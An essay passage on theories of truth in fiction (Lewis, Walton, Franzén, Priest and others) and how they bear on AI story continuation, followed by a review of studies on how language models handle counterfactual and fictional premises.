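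A genre convention can also misinform when it concerns something real. In thrillers, a guard knocked unconscious usually wakes an hour later with a headache, though a real guard might have a brain haemorrhage. Few readers will look to Scrulch for facts about real animals, but some may pick up first aid from a thriller, so a model has more reason to be careful with the thriller convention.

### Mrs Verloc and the newspaper

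In Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent*, Mrs Verloc kills her husband and is terrified of the gallows. A man named Ossipon steals her money and abandons her on the train. Later, a newspaper headline reports that a lady passenger has killed herself by jumping from a cross-Channel boat. Conrad never names the passenger, but readers have no doubt she was Mrs Verloc.

Walton used this case against the reality principle. If the events of the novel had really happened, another desperate woman could easily have crossed the Channel that night, so a careful detective would want more evidence, but readers do not need it.

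Their confidence makes sense if Conrad conveyed the fact without stating it. The philosopher Paul Grice called this *conversational implicature*. Hearers assume that a speaker is cooperating, so they expect what he says to be relevant. A stranger's suicide would be irrelevant to the story. The narrator can count on readers to notice this, so by mentioning the headline he conveys that the dead woman is Mrs Verloc. Franzén (2023), in *Implicating fictional truth*, points out that we would draw the same conclusion from a report of real events. He credits the philosopher Derek Matravers with the explanation.

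Users often leave hints of this kind. Suppose a user writes that a feverish sailor climbed on deck at midnight, and then that the ship's log for the next morning records a man lost overboard. If the model continues with the sailor eating breakfast, it contradicts no stated fact, but it misses the hint that he was the man lost.

Franzén argues that Grice's theory can apply to fiction, even though Grice developed it for assertions and novelists do not assert what they write. The argument relies on Lewis's idea that storytelling is pretence: if Conan Doyle can pretend to tell us something, he can also pretend to hint at it.

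Franzén extends the account to nostrils and dragons using the work of the linguist Stephen Levinson, who thinks that some implicatures arise by default. One of Levinson's rules is that "what is simply described is stereotypically exemplified", so a person whose nose is never mentioned has the usual number of nostrils, and a dragon breathes fire. Another rule is that what isn't said, isn't, so if a story says that Holmes has two pounds in his pocket, he does not have three. These defaults rest on general expectations about language, so they hold even when the speaker did not have the point in mind. Conan Doyle, for example, probably never thought about a third nostril. The account can therefore apply to a model's text without anyone having to decide whether the model intended anything.

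The clearest objection is that authors use what they imply to mislead readers. The narrator of Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* lets readers trust him until the final pages, when he turns out to be the murderer. Franzén replies that only what the author has conveyed and not withdrawn by the end of the work should count as true in the story. This works well for a finished novel, but a role-play may have no planned end, so whatever a participant has implied so far stays open to correction.

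Franzén accepts that implicature cannot fill every gap. If a story has Napoleon win at Waterloo, readers infer that he goes on ruling France. They cannot get this from what was typical of France in late 1815, when he was not emperor, so they have to ask what would have followed from his victory. Franzén therefore applies the reality principle last. A claim is true in the story if it would be true supposing that everything the author pretends to state or convey, and does not withdraw, were true. This is Walton's formula with a longer list of primary truths. It handles Scrulch and Mrs Verloc without giving up the real facts about tuberculosis, so it is the strongest single account in this section.

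### Truths that depend on the conversation

Perhaps no single principle is right for everyone. García-Carpintero reads Lewis as offering several analyses because each captures how some people talk about fiction. On that view, a historian explaining how the magazine tale's first readers understood it can be right to say that the sailor recovers, while a doctor discussing the case with students can be right to say that he does not.

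Bourne and Caddick Bourne develop a more detailed version based on Lewis's later work on knowledge. A father who has watched his daughter walk into school knows that she is there. If a sceptic asks whether he might have dropped off a goblin in disguise, he can no longer ignore that possibility, and in that conversation it is no longer true to say that he knows. Bourne and Caddick Bourne think that defaults in fiction, such as the assumption that Harry Potter has his own teeth, lapse in the same way.

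Events outside a book can also end a default. In 2016 a Black actor, Noma Dumezweni, played Hermione in the stage play *Harry Potter and the Cursed Child*. J. K. Rowling said the books had never specified white skin. Bourne and Caddick Bourne agree that the text leaves it open, but suspect that Hermione was white by default in many earlier conversations because readers had ignored every other possibility. The casting ended that default and left her colour open.

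On this account, a default can rest on a prejudice. Listeners may assume a torturer in a story is a man because they associate cruelty with men, and Levinson's own example, from the early 1980s, was that "He smiled at the secretary" suggests the secretary is a woman. Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that the fault lies in what people ignore, not in the theory that describes it. That is fair to the theory, but it gives a model no reason to copy the default. Even if a model has learned from decades of fiction about female secretaries, it can make a secretary any sex without contradicting the user's story.

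Bourne and Caddick Bourne argue that when someone destroys a truth about a novel by asking an awkward question, the change is usually temporary, which makes the idea less absurd than it may seem. If a teacher suggests that the weird sisters in *Macbeth* are just strange women, not witches, the class may discuss it for a while and then go back to calling them witches. The question would stay open only if the teacher kept raising it. But some changes last. Since *The Turn of the Screw*, adult readers suspect delusion so readily that a writer can hardly make a ghost real just by having someone see it.

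The practical lesson for role-play holds even if the theory is wrong. A user who asks whether the ship's doctor is really qualified raises a possibility that nobody was considering. The model can decide that the doctor is qualified or that he isn't, but it should not continue as if the user had never asked.

### Only what the text states

The simplest response to all these disputes is to deny that there is anything to fill in. Lewis's Analysis 0 nearly does this. It counts φ as true in f if and only if φ holds at every world in T(f), with no ranking by closeness. García-Carpintero reports that Lewis meant it for people who keep telling others not to read anything into a story. It makes so little true in the stories that even the number of Holmes's nostrils is left open.

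D'Alessandro denies that stories contain unstated facts, a view he calls *explicitism*, and he bases it on what a sequel could reveal. He argues that genre doesn't settle what a sequel can reveal, because series do change genre. This is his reply to the objection that a realistic novel such as *War and Peace* could hardly have a sequel in which conspirators from the Andromeda galaxy turn out to have arranged Pierre and Natasha's marriage. The first two of Jeff Lindsay's *Dexter* novels, for example, are naturalistic crime thrillers, but the third introduces the pagan god Moloch.

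The best objection to explicitism is that nobody could read this way. A reader who claimed to have no idea whether Ophelia is human would have misunderstood *Hamlet*. D'Alessandro agrees, but he thinks the reader's mistake is failing to *suppose* something reasonable. Authors cannot spell everything out, so readers cooperate by supplying what the author probably had in mind. He compares this to hearing a man say that he is hungry, likes pears and has one in front of him. You may reasonably expect him to eat it, but that doesn't make it true according to what he told you.

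Under this reply, anyone continuing a story can still suppose nearly everything that explicitism excludes from the story's truths. A model still has to decide what to suppose about the sailor, and calling the result a reasonable supposition instead of a truth does not help it choose. The other principles all become competing accounts of which suppositions are reasonable.

The table applies each view to the 1840 tale (assuming its readers all blame damp air), Scrulch and Mrs Verloc. The first row applies the reality principle to the stated facts alone, without Franzén's additions.

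| View | The dry cabin will cure the sailor | Scrulch breathes fire | The dead passenger is Mrs Verloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality principle | False, because he needs vitamin C | False, because no real animal does | Unsettled, because it could be someone else |
| Mutual belief principle | True | False, because readers do not believe such an animal would | Unsettled |
| Genre convention | Unsettled, unless similar stories cure scurvy this way | True | Unsettled |
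| Franzén's implicature account | True, because the ending conveys it | True, because a typical dragon does | True, because the headline would otherwise be irrelevant |
| Bourne and Caddick Bourne's contextualism | True until someone raises another cause | True until someone raises a dragon without fire | True until someone raises another passenger |
| Explicitism | Not true, but reasonable for those readers to suppose | Not true, but reasonable to suppose | Not true, but reasonable to suppose |

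## What follows in a counterfactual, impossible or esoteric setting?

The whaling scenes so far have taken place in a world much like ours, but other stories deliberately depart from it. An alternate history changes a past event, and some fantasies contain things that could not exist anywhere. An esoteric setting takes for granted an occult or spiritual system, such as astrology or tarot, that some real people believe in. In each case, the writer has to decide how much else changes as well.

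### The year the lemon trees died

Suppose a user begins a story by saying that a blight killed every citrus tree on earth in 1790. The scene is again set aboard a whaler in 1840, where a sailor has scurvy. What can the doctor give him?

Lewis's idea of closeness between worlds offers a way to work this out. Badura lists the criteria that Lewis published in 1979, with the most important first:

1. Avoid large, widespread breaches of the laws of nature.
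2. Keep as much of history as possible exactly as it was.
3. Avoid small, local breaches of the laws of nature.
4. Keep particular facts roughly similar, even facts that people care about a great deal.

Everything before 1790 stays the same. Lind's experiment still happened, so the doctor may have read about lemons even if he has never seen one. The blight may need a small exception to the laws of nature, since no known disease kills every citrus tree. The story gives no reason to assume a larger exception, so human bodies still need vitamin C and the sailor still lacks it.

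In 1795 the navy has no lemon juice to issue, so crews on long voyages keep getting scurvy. The Admiralty knows that fruit used to work against it and will look for a substitute. James Cook carried sauerkraut in 1768, and both cabbage and potatoes contain vitamin C. By 1840 a whaler could well have barrels of both on board, so the doctor might send to the galley for raw potatoes.

The more distant consequences are guesswork. With a sicker fleet, Britain might have lost at Trafalgar in 1805, or the battle might never have happened. If the outcome differs among the closest worlds, no particular outcome is true in the story until somebody writes it.

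A writer could keep 1840 familiar by inventing a chemist who finds a perfect substitute in 1791, so that history then goes on as it really did. This counts for little in Lewis's ranking, which puts rough similarity last. But most writers don't want to apply the ranking strictly. Queen Victoria's parents married in 1818, after a death in the royal family had left the succession in doubt, and a different war with France could easily have prevented the marriage. Readers will still accept Victoria on the throne in this story, because meeting familiar people in an altered world is a convention of the genre, but they are less likely to accept lemonade at the captain's table.

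In *Extracting fictional truth from unreliable sources*, Maier and Semeijn describe how readers might keep track of such changes. A reader starts with a *workspace*, a temporary copy of what she takes to be common knowledge between herself and the author, and adds each sentence of the story to it. When a sentence conflicts with something already there, she deletes as little as possible, starting with what she is most willing to give up. Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land* opens with a Martian named Smith, so she deletes the fact that Mars is uninhabited and keeps nearly everything else.

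For the blight, she would delete the navy's lemon juice. That leaves the ship without a remedy for scurvy, so a model also has to reason about causes to work out that the ship would carry potatoes instead. It then has to remember the deletion, because real writing about scurvy mentions lemons so often that one could easily reappear ten paragraphs later. The next section reports how accurately models reason from false premises.

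### Why one contradiction makes everything true

A worldwide citrus blight is possible, but some stories contradict themselves, and Lewis's original analysis fails for them. Watson has only one war wound, yet it is in his shoulder in some Holmes stories and in his leg in others. No possible world fits all of this, so under Lewis's analysis every claim is true in the stories, including the claim that Holmes is a teapot.

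Classical logic leads to the same result by a rule that logicians call *explosion*:

1. Watson's wound is in his shoulder.
2. Watson's wound is not in his shoulder (because it is in his leg, and he has only one).
3. Either Watson's wound is in his shoulder or Holmes is a teapot. This follows from line 1, since an "or" sentence needs only one true half.
4. Holmes is a teapot. This follows from lines 2 and 3.

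Lewis repaired this by dividing the story into *maximal consistent fragments*, each of which keeps as much of the text as it can without contradicting itself. Under his method of *intersection*, a claim is true in the story if it is true in every fragment. Under *union*, which he came to prefer in 1983, it needs to be true in only one. Intersection leaves the location of Watson's wound open. Union makes it true that the wound is in his shoulder and true that it is in his leg, but not that it is in both places, so two claims can be true in a story when their conjunction is not.

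Both methods suit accidental contradictions. If six lemons become thirty halfway through a role-play, nobody intended the contradiction, so the model can continue with whichever number the plot depends on.

### Sylvan's box

Some stories contain deliberate contradictions. In the story *Sylvan's Box* (Priest, 1997), Priest visits the farmhouse of his friend Richard Sylvan, a philosopher who has recently died. Among Sylvan's papers he finds a small cardboard box labelled "Impossible Object". The box is completely empty and also has a carved wooden figurine fixed to its base. Priest touches the inside to make sure. Sylvan's literary executor, Nick Griffin, looks into the box and is just as shaken. At the end, Griffin buries the box and Priest also drives away with it.

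Priest follows the story with a comprehension test. The correct answers include that the meeting took place in Australia, that Nick left the property once, and that nobody shot the box to the moon. The answer to whether the box was empty is "Yes and no". The text does not state the country or the number of Nick's trips, but readers can work them out as they would in any other story.

Lewis's fragments give the wrong result here. In one fragment the box is empty and in another it holds a figurine, and neither would astonish anyone. The two men are astonished because the box is both empty and occupied, which no consistent fragment can include. Priest concludes that the story's logic must be *paraconsistent*, meaning that a contradiction does not imply every statement.

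He also describes most of the story as his real visit, changed as little as possible to include the box. As with the lemon blight, adding the box means dropping the fact that he found no such box in reality. But it is hard to say where the changes should stop. A box that is both empty and occupied should have two different weights, and light should both hit the figurine and miss it. These problems don't come up in the story, partly because nobody weighs the box.

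Nolan (2007), in *A Consistent Reading of “Sylvan’s Box”*, points out that the story also makes sense if the narrator only *believes* that he has found a contradictory box. That would explain his shock and his strange report of the ending. Badura and Berto, in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*, reply that everything looks normal to the narrator when he is not looking into the box, and that a colleague confirms what he saw. They add that many Stephen King stories also begin realistically, and readers do not always conclude that the hero is going mad. Nolan accepts that fiction can be inconsistent and is happy to prefer the contradictory reading. He offers the consistent reading to people who think that impossible stories cannot exist.

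### Ranking impossible worlds

Badura and Berto accept the contradiction and add *impossible worlds*, where a sentence can be both true and false and the usual rules of inference can fail. There are then worlds where the whole of "Sylvan's Box" is true. But in some of them Priest also floats in the air in a tutu, which he doesn't do in the story.

To deal with these worlds, Badura and Berto use belief revision, the part of logic concerned with how people should change their minds. Each reader ranks all the worlds by how plausible she finds them. When she reads a sentence, she moves every world where it is true ahead of every world where it isn't, and otherwise keeps her old order. Badura and Berto then combine the readers' rankings. The author's ranking comes first, and the others break ties. Their definition is roughly this:

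*φ is true in f if and only if φ holds at every world that makes the explicit content of f true and that the group, after revising its ranking with that content, finds most plausible among the worlds that fit its common beliefs.*

They illustrate it with three worlds and two readers, Priest and Nolan. The first is the actual world, which both readers find most plausible before they start. In the other two, the box is both empty and not empty, but some unrelated claim B is false in the second and true in the third. We can let B be the claim about the tutu. After reading the story, both readers rank these two worlds above the actual one. Nolan has no preference between them, but Priest finds the second more plausible, and his ranking decides because he is the author. B is false in that world, so it is not true in the story that Priest floats in a tutu.

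This stops the explosion, but since impossible worlds can break any rule of inference, what else is true in the story depends largely on the ranking and very little on logic alone. The theory has Priest keep his feet on the floor because readers find that more plausible, but it does not explain why they do. Badura and Berto answer that everyone in the debate already relies on such judgements when they call a result intuitive. That seems fair, but it means a model can't use the theory to fill a gap unless it already has a good sense of what readers will find plausible.

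### The Tower of Goldbach

Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In "The Tower of Goldbach", a 2000 story by the philosopher Tamar Gendler, mathematicians prove the conjecture and God punishes their pride by decreeing that twelve will no longer be the sum of two primes. He will relent if they find twelve righteous people. They find seven in one place and five in another, but seven and five no longer make twelve.

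Lewis's fragments work even less well for this story than for Priest's. Each location of Watson's wound is possible on its own, but "twelve is not the sum of two primes" is impossible by itself, because five plus seven is twelve in every possible world. No consistent fragment can include it, so both of Lewis's methods remove the decree and, with it, the reason the mathematicians are upset. Badura and Berto's account can keep the decree. The most plausible worlds for this story would be those where twelve is not the sum of two primes but the rest of arithmetic works well enough for people to count to seven.

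Goldbach's conjecture raises a further problem for Lewis. *Conjectures on Goldbach's Conjecture Denoted As Every Prime Number Under One Hundred* (Marraccini, 2026) quotes Wikipedia's statement that the conjecture holds for all numbers below 4 × 10¹⁸ but remains unproven. If it fails for some larger number, the mathematicians' proof is impossible too, and Lewis's original analysis would make everything true in the story even without God's decree. Readers plainly do not need to settle an open problem in number theory to say what happens in the story.

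A review of Priest's *Sylvan's box* on the MaRDI portal gives the usual view that a character may square the circle, but the author cannot describe in detail how he did it. The same practical limit applies to a model. It can write that a mathematician proved that five and seven do not make twelve, but if the user asks to see the proof, any proof the model writes will contain a mistake. The model would do better to keep the proof out of the story, for example by having the mathematician burn the page.

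### Characters who know they are fictional

In Luigi Pirandello's play *Six Characters in Search of an Author*, six people tell a theatre company that they are characters whose author has lost interest in them. Satık argues in *The fourth wall against possibilism on truth-in-fiction* that accounts based on possible worlds cannot explain what is true in such a play.

The problem comes from Lewis's view that "actual" works like "now" and refers to whichever world the speaker is in. The Mother, one of the six characters, exists at every world where the events of the play happen, so she is actual at each of them. But according to the play she is a fictional character, which Satık takes to mean, on a possible-worlds account, that she is not actual. That can't be true at any world where she exists. The same problem arises in John Barth's *Lost in the Funhouse*, where a character called Ambrose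 comes to believe, correctly, that he is fictional. A possible world can easily contain a man who believes this falsely, but on this account no possible world contains a man who is right about it.

Satık traces the problem to the requirement that worlds be complete and consistent, so impossible worlds may solve it. Badura and Berto already use them for the film *Last Action Hero*, in which one character is both fictional and human.

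Characters who talk to their audience raise a related difficulty. In the television series *House of Cards*, Frank Underwood explains his secret schemes to the viewers. If those viewers existed in his world, the schemes would no longer be secret. Satık suggests that "speaks to the audience" here means only that a character makes a one-sided attempt to reach real people. This works for Underwood, but less well for *Peter Pan*, where Peter asks the audience to clap to save Tinker Bell and the plot depends on whether they do.

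A role-play is more like *Peter Pan*, because the user can always answer. Suppose the ship's doctor tells the user he suspects that somebody is writing his lines. He is right, and the model has to decide what else he now knows. The approach that worked for the lemon blight also works here. The doctor has learned one new fact, but he still doesn't know what vitamin C is, unless the user wants him to know more.

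### When the narrator approves of cruelty

Readers who accept a Martian or an impossible box may still reject a moral judgement. Maier and Semeijn discuss a very short story, "Fish Tank", in which a girl is grounded for kicking a neighbour's dog and takes revenge on her father by killing his beloved fish with bleach. The narrator says it was a good thing she did, because her father was really annoying. Many readers do not accept that this was good, even in the story, a reaction philosophers call *imaginative resistance*. Maier and Semeijn cite experiments by Kim and colleagues (2018) and by Altshuler and Maier (2020) as evidence that readers do not always accept such a judgement even from an all-knowing narrator.

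A reader could remove from the workspace the belief that killing animals for no good reason is wrong, and imagine a world with a different morality. Most would rather keep the belief and treat the last sentence as somebody's opinion. If it is the author's opinion, the reader stops imagining and starts disagreeing with a real person. But it may belong to a mistaken narrator. For example, Huckleberry Finn reports that the widow Douglas grumbles over her food before supper, and readers understand that she is saying grace.

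This describes what readers do without explaining why moral beliefs are so hard to give up. Gendler argues that readers are unwilling to imagine moral claims they reject. Her story about twelve is meant to show that people can imagine impossible things, so impossibility can't be the reason they refuse. She thinks they refuse because a moral claim in a story also invites them to see the real world that way.

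Other philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Stephen Yablo, think the problem arises because some facts depend on others. An author who has described a spiteful girl killing fish has already settled that she did wrong, so a later sentence cannot simply add that she did right. In Yablo's example, children pick up a five-fingered maple leaf and the narrator calls it oval. Readers balk at this too, even though the claim is not a moral one.

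The leaf is good evidence that unwillingness is not the whole explanation. But the tower is a problem for the other side, because whether twelve is the sum of two primes also depends on more basic facts, and many readers accept the story anyway. They may do so partly because Gendler gives the change a cause and lets it affect the plot, whereas the narrator of "Fish Tank" only announces a judgement. A writer who wants readers to approve of Sara could change the facts the judgement depends on, for instance by having the fish carry a plague.

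Unstated moral beliefs also cause problems. Badura and Berto repeat Andrea Bonomi and Sandro Zucchi's objection to Lewis's Analysis 2. In the example, Kurt, an opponent of the Nazis, writes a novel in Nazi Germany with a Jewish hero, Shlomi, and a Nazi villain, Becker. Because the analysis fills gaps with the beliefs of the author's community, it implies that Shlomi is an inferior human being in Kurt's novel. Badura and Berto avoid this by giving Kurt's beliefs priority, or by using the beliefs of the people who interpret the novel instead of those of his community.

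A model can avoid the mistake more simply by treating a period's prejudices as characters' beliefs. If the captain of the whaler flogs a man with scurvy for laziness, the crew may think he was right to do it, but the model does not have to narrate the scene as if he was.

### An astrologer joins the whaler

Suppose the whaler takes on a passenger who casts horoscopes and tells the captain that a storm will come on Thursday. The user has not said whether astrology works in this story.

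If it does, the stars foretell the storm, and the writer again has to decide how far the change spreads. If horoscopes reliably predicted storms, insurers would have noticed long before 1840, and most ships would carry an astrologer. The writer can keep the world familiar by making the astrologer's gift rare or his predictions vague. The astrologer also doesn't know about Neptune, which astronomers first identified in 1846 and modern astrologers associate with the sea. If modern astrology is true in the story, Neptune is already influencing the crew in 1840. Like the doctor who knows nothing of vitamin C, the astrologer will then get some predictions wrong for a reason he has no way of finding out.

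In a different story, the crew believe in astrology but it doesn't work. A storm the astrologer predicts for Thursday may still come, because storms are common at sea. The crew will remember the prediction if it does, and the astrologer will blame an error in his chart if it doesn't. Their belief can still drive the plot, since the captain may change course to avoid the predicted storm and run into ice.

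If the user gives no hint, the genre helps to decide between these two stories. Maier and Semeijn note that readers of *A Christmas Carol* accept a ghost as real, while the same sentence about a ghost in *A Study in Scarlet* would make them think Watson was hallucinating. A realistic whaling story suggests a mistaken astrologer, while a tale with sea dragons leaves more room for a genuine one. The model can also leave the question open, since one storm on one Thursday is consistent with both.

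Suppose the user stops the story, gives her own date of birth and asks for a reading. The model could reply with the same words it wrote for the astrologer, but it would no longer be deciding what is true. An author can make it true in a story that Mars causes mutinies just by writing it. Maier and Semeijn note that a historian cannot do this. If he writes that Napoleon was 1.47 metres tall, he is right only if Napoleon really was that tall. Likewise, a prediction about the user's marriage is true only if it matches what really happens.

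A request for a spell to summon Scrulch the dragon would not raise this problem, because neither the user nor the model believes in dragons. On Maier and Semeijn's account, a reader stores what she learns from a novel as true "in this story", whereas she adds what she learns from a newspaper directly to her beliefs about the world. Even if somebody seriously claimed to have met a Martian, most people would suspect a joke before giving up what they know about Mars. A user who believes in astrology has no similar reason to doubt an astrological reading, so she may treat it as she would a newspaper report and turn down a job because of it.

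Many people who ask for an astrology reading don't believe in it and want entertainment or a prompt for thinking about their lives, so a lecture on astronomy would be a poor answer. The model can truthfully tell a user what astrologers say about her sign, because that is a fact about astrology whether or not the stars affect anyone. A later section covers the rules some developers have published about answering within a belief system in this way. The risk is greater when the user wants to know what will happen to her, especially if her health or money depends on the answer.

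She may also ask without leaving the story. Suppose she plays a sailor who shares her date of birth and illness, and he asks the astrologer whether he should stop taking his medicine. She may be asking about her own medicine, so the model should answer that question in its own voice, though the astrologer can go on predicting storms.

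## What do language models in fact assume about a story world?

A model continuing the story in which a blight killed every citrus tree in 1790 can get the facts of that world wrong in three ways. It can import a real fact that the story excludes, as when the captain of the whaler drinks lemonade in 1840. It can drop a real fact that the story depends on, which has probably happened if the doctor feeds the sailor raw potatoes for a month and his scurvy gets worse, because raw potatoes contain vitamin C, which still cures scurvy there. It can also contradict a stated fact, as when the user gave the ship nine barrels of potatoes but the cook complains a page later that it sailed without any.

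If the lemonade appears long after the user mentioned the blight, the model could also have lost track of that detail. The mistake looks the same to a reader either way, but the remedies differ. Repeating the premise helps a model that has lost track of it, but may do little for one that writes lemonade just after the blight is mentioned.

### How well do models' answers fit Lewis's theory?

Pichler and Pagel (2026), in *Evaluating Humanities Theory Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' judgments about stories match Lewis's theory. They turned the theory into three rules: the reality principle, the mutual belief principle, and a rule that only what the text states, or what follows from it, is true in the story.

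They wrote German sentences about two short stories, Arthur Schnitzler's "Amerika" and Wolfgang Borchert's "Das Brot", and labelled each sentence true or false under each rule. They kept only the labels both annotators agreed on, which left 68 to 74 sentences for each story and rule. For example, they labelled it true in "Amerika" under all three rules that Anna was once the narrator's lover. They labelled it true only under the mutual belief principle that the emperor of Austria-Hungary is called Franz Joseph, because the story never mentions him and they based the reality principle on what is true today.

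Pichler and Pagel had four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, a version of Gemini Flash, Qwen 3 Next and Ministral 14B) each read the whole story and judge one sentence at a time. In the plain prompt, they told the model to act as a literary scholar and label the sentence true or false. In the theory prompt, they added one of Lewis's definitions. They scored the labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected sentences. Always choosing the more common label would score about 0.4.

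Gemini Flash scored highest throughout. Its top scores on the two stories were 1.00 and 0.99 for stated facts, 0.92 and 0.84 for the reality principle, and 0.91 and 0.87 for the mutual belief principle. Explaining the theory in the prompt usually lowered scores. The models averaged 0.82 on Schnitzler and 0.83 on Borchert with the plain prompt, and 0.67 and 0.66 with the theory prompts.

That drop is probably weak evidence about literary understanding. Pichler and Pagel compared the plain and theory prompts using McNemar's test, which checks whether two prompts lead to different results on the same sentences more often than chance would explain. The difference was significant in only 17% of comparisons. A few very large drops seem to account for much of the average. On a related task, Claude's score with a theory prompt fell to zero, lower than it would have scored by giving every sentence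 the same label, so it may not have returned labels in the required form.

The plain prompt does not tell a model which rule to use, so its answers show which rule it comes closest to by default. For Borchert's story, the best answers matched the stated-facts rule much better than the reality principle (0.99 against 0.84). For Schnitzler's, they matched the reality principle slightly better (0.92 against 0.88), a gap of about three sentences. These results are not evidence that models consistently follow any one of Lewis's rules.

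The labels for the reality principle are also questionable. Lewis compares whole histories, so a story world that otherwise matches ours has the emperor who was reigning at the time of the story. The answer that Franz Joseph is emperor in "Amerika" is right by Lewis's own account, but Pichler and Pagel would mark it wrong.

The test also did not let models answer that the story leaves a point open. Pichler and Pagel offered that option in a separate test based on the German theorist Wolfgang Iser, who held that readers make sense of a text by filling its gaps. For example, "Amerika" does not say whether Anna left the narrator, so the right label is that the text does not fully settle it. The best scores on this second test were 0.75 and 0.78. Models seem to be worse at noticing that a story leaves something open than at judging what it settles, although choosing among three answers is also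 harder than choosing between two.

Pichler and Pagel tested how models judge sentences, which is a different task from writing the next one. They accept that their test cannot show why a model answers as it does. Experiments that give the model a false premise come closer to what a writer needs.

### When real knowledge overrides the premise

An early study of models as fiction writers found them unreliable even about the real world. In *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) tested nine models on 885 statements, including facts, conspiracy theories, stereotypes and claims from fiction. They asked about each statement in several ways, from "Is this true?" to "I believe the following statement is false. Do you think I am right?" Only GPT-4 Turbo and zephyr-7b-alpha, a small open model, were fairly consistent. GPT-3 agreed with a user who said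 affirmative action was necessary and also with one who said it was not.

Khatun and Brown reasoned that a model needs a stable picture of the real world before it can change that picture for a story. This seems too strict, since a novelist with no firm opinion about a conspiracy theory can still write a good thriller in which it is true. In a second experiment, which is more relevant to fiction, they asked four of the models for 500-word stories in which a given statement was true, such as that unicorns exist. The stories based on fictional claims all had the same plot, in which nobody believes in unicorns until somebody goes into the jungle and finds one. These stories did what the prompt asked, but they began in the real world and treated the premise as a discovery. No model wrote about a world where unicorns had always been ordinary.

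Later models write much longer and more consistent stories, but they can still reason badly from a false premise. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris.

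One study tested GPT-4o, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, on whether one event causes another under a given premise. Guessing would be right half the time. When the premise repeated something true, the models were right at least 90% of the time. When it added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy fell to between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted facts the models had learned, accuracy fell almost to 50%, and their answers switched between following the premise and following the real facts. Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples helped only slightly with the contradictory premises.

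Some of those errors may come from unclear questions. In one example, the premise is that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether such rain promotes cactus growth. The expected answer is yes, because cacti grow in deserts. But someone could accept the premise and still answer no, because too much water rots a cactus. The premise does not determine which of these real facts should matter more.

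Problems in formal logic avoid this difficulty because the premises alone settle the answer. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on six sets of reasoning problems. Some problems matched what the models knew and others conflicted with it, for instance by treating all cats as Siamese. The models averaged 72% on the problems that matched and 58% on those that conflicted, even though they were told to use only the premises. The gap did not widen much with longer chains of reasoning, but it did with negation, exceeding 30 percentage points for arguments such as "either A or B; not A; therefore B".

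So on average the conflict reduced the models' right answers by about a fifth. Asking a model to state whether the conclusion was believable before reasoning about it halved the gap, to 7 points. The same method might help with fiction, though Joishy and colleagues did not test it on stories. Before writing the galley scene, for example, a model could note that a real ship of 1840 might carry lemons but the ship in the story cannot.

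A model can use a premise without believing it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed false facts in the instructions given to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Before any special training, the model stated such a fact as its own knowledge in only 9% of answers to simple questions. When it went along with the fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

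Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into the words they point towards. As the untrained model processed text that accepted a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared well above their usual level. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model that would believe the fact, so they treated this as a starting point to improve on. A storyteller needs something closer to the untrained model, which can work from a premise while still representing it as untrue. The only behaviour that would spoil a scene is its habit of citing the prompt.

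Size seems to help a model recognise what kind of premise it has been given. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports that larger open models were more accurate at telling apart true, altered and invented data about Czech and Slovak local matters.

### When a premise pushes out facts the story needs

A model can also apply a premise too broadly. If New York were in Canada, the Eiffel Tower would still be in France, and a model that placed the tower in Canada would be applying the premise to a fact it doesn't affect. Yamin and colleagues call this *context-overfitting*, as opposed to *context-ignoring*, where a model relies on what it learned in training instead of the premise. GPT-5 almost never made mistakes in their tests with a single irrelevant premise.

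Fantasy stories contain many invented facts, and a large number of them can make a model's judgments about real facts less stable. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 open models on true statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They recorded which statements each model accepted, then asked again after giving it a list of 100 statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some lists drew on well-known fiction, such as the statement that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used names the researchers had made up, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates.

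The median model stopped accepting 27% of the true statements about real cities, such as that Surat is in India, after reading about cities from known fiction, and just over half after reading about newly invented cities. For true statements about the meanings of words, it stopped accepting 34% after reading material from known fiction and between 49% and 67% after reading material with newly invented words.

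These rates probably overstate how much a story would change what a model accepts as true. The models could answer "true", "false" or "neither true nor false", and Dies and colleagues counted either of the last two as giving up a true belief. After a hundred statements about places like Norminsk, a model might reasonably answer as if Surat could be invented too. Many of the statements that models gave up were also obscure or ambiguous, such as one placing Lima in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio.

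The researchers ran a second test without putting invented statements in the prompt. They trained a simple classifier to recognise true statements from the models' internal activity, then retrained it with the invented statements labelled as true. The classifier's output changed for fewer than 8% of the true statements in every subject. How the models internally separate true statements from invented ones therefore seems fairly robust, and the larger effect seems to depend on what is in the prompt.

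Human readers show a similar pattern. In Goodstein and Weisberg's experiment, people accepted fewer scientific facts in unrealistic stories, even when the story gave no reason to doubt them. If the same happens when a model writes, moving the whaler to the seas of Jamoates could make the model less likely to treat bleeding gums as a sign of scurvy, even though the story never says that bodies work differently there. A user who wants ordinary medicine in such a story may benefit from saying so.

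### Can models spot a contradiction?

A model that cannot find a contradiction in a finished story will struggle to repair one in its own. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, built a test of this skill from Lewis's theory. They define a *continuity error* roughly as follows:

*A claim φ is a continuity error in f if the other facts of f, together with the readers' beliefs that also hold in f, imply that φ is false.*

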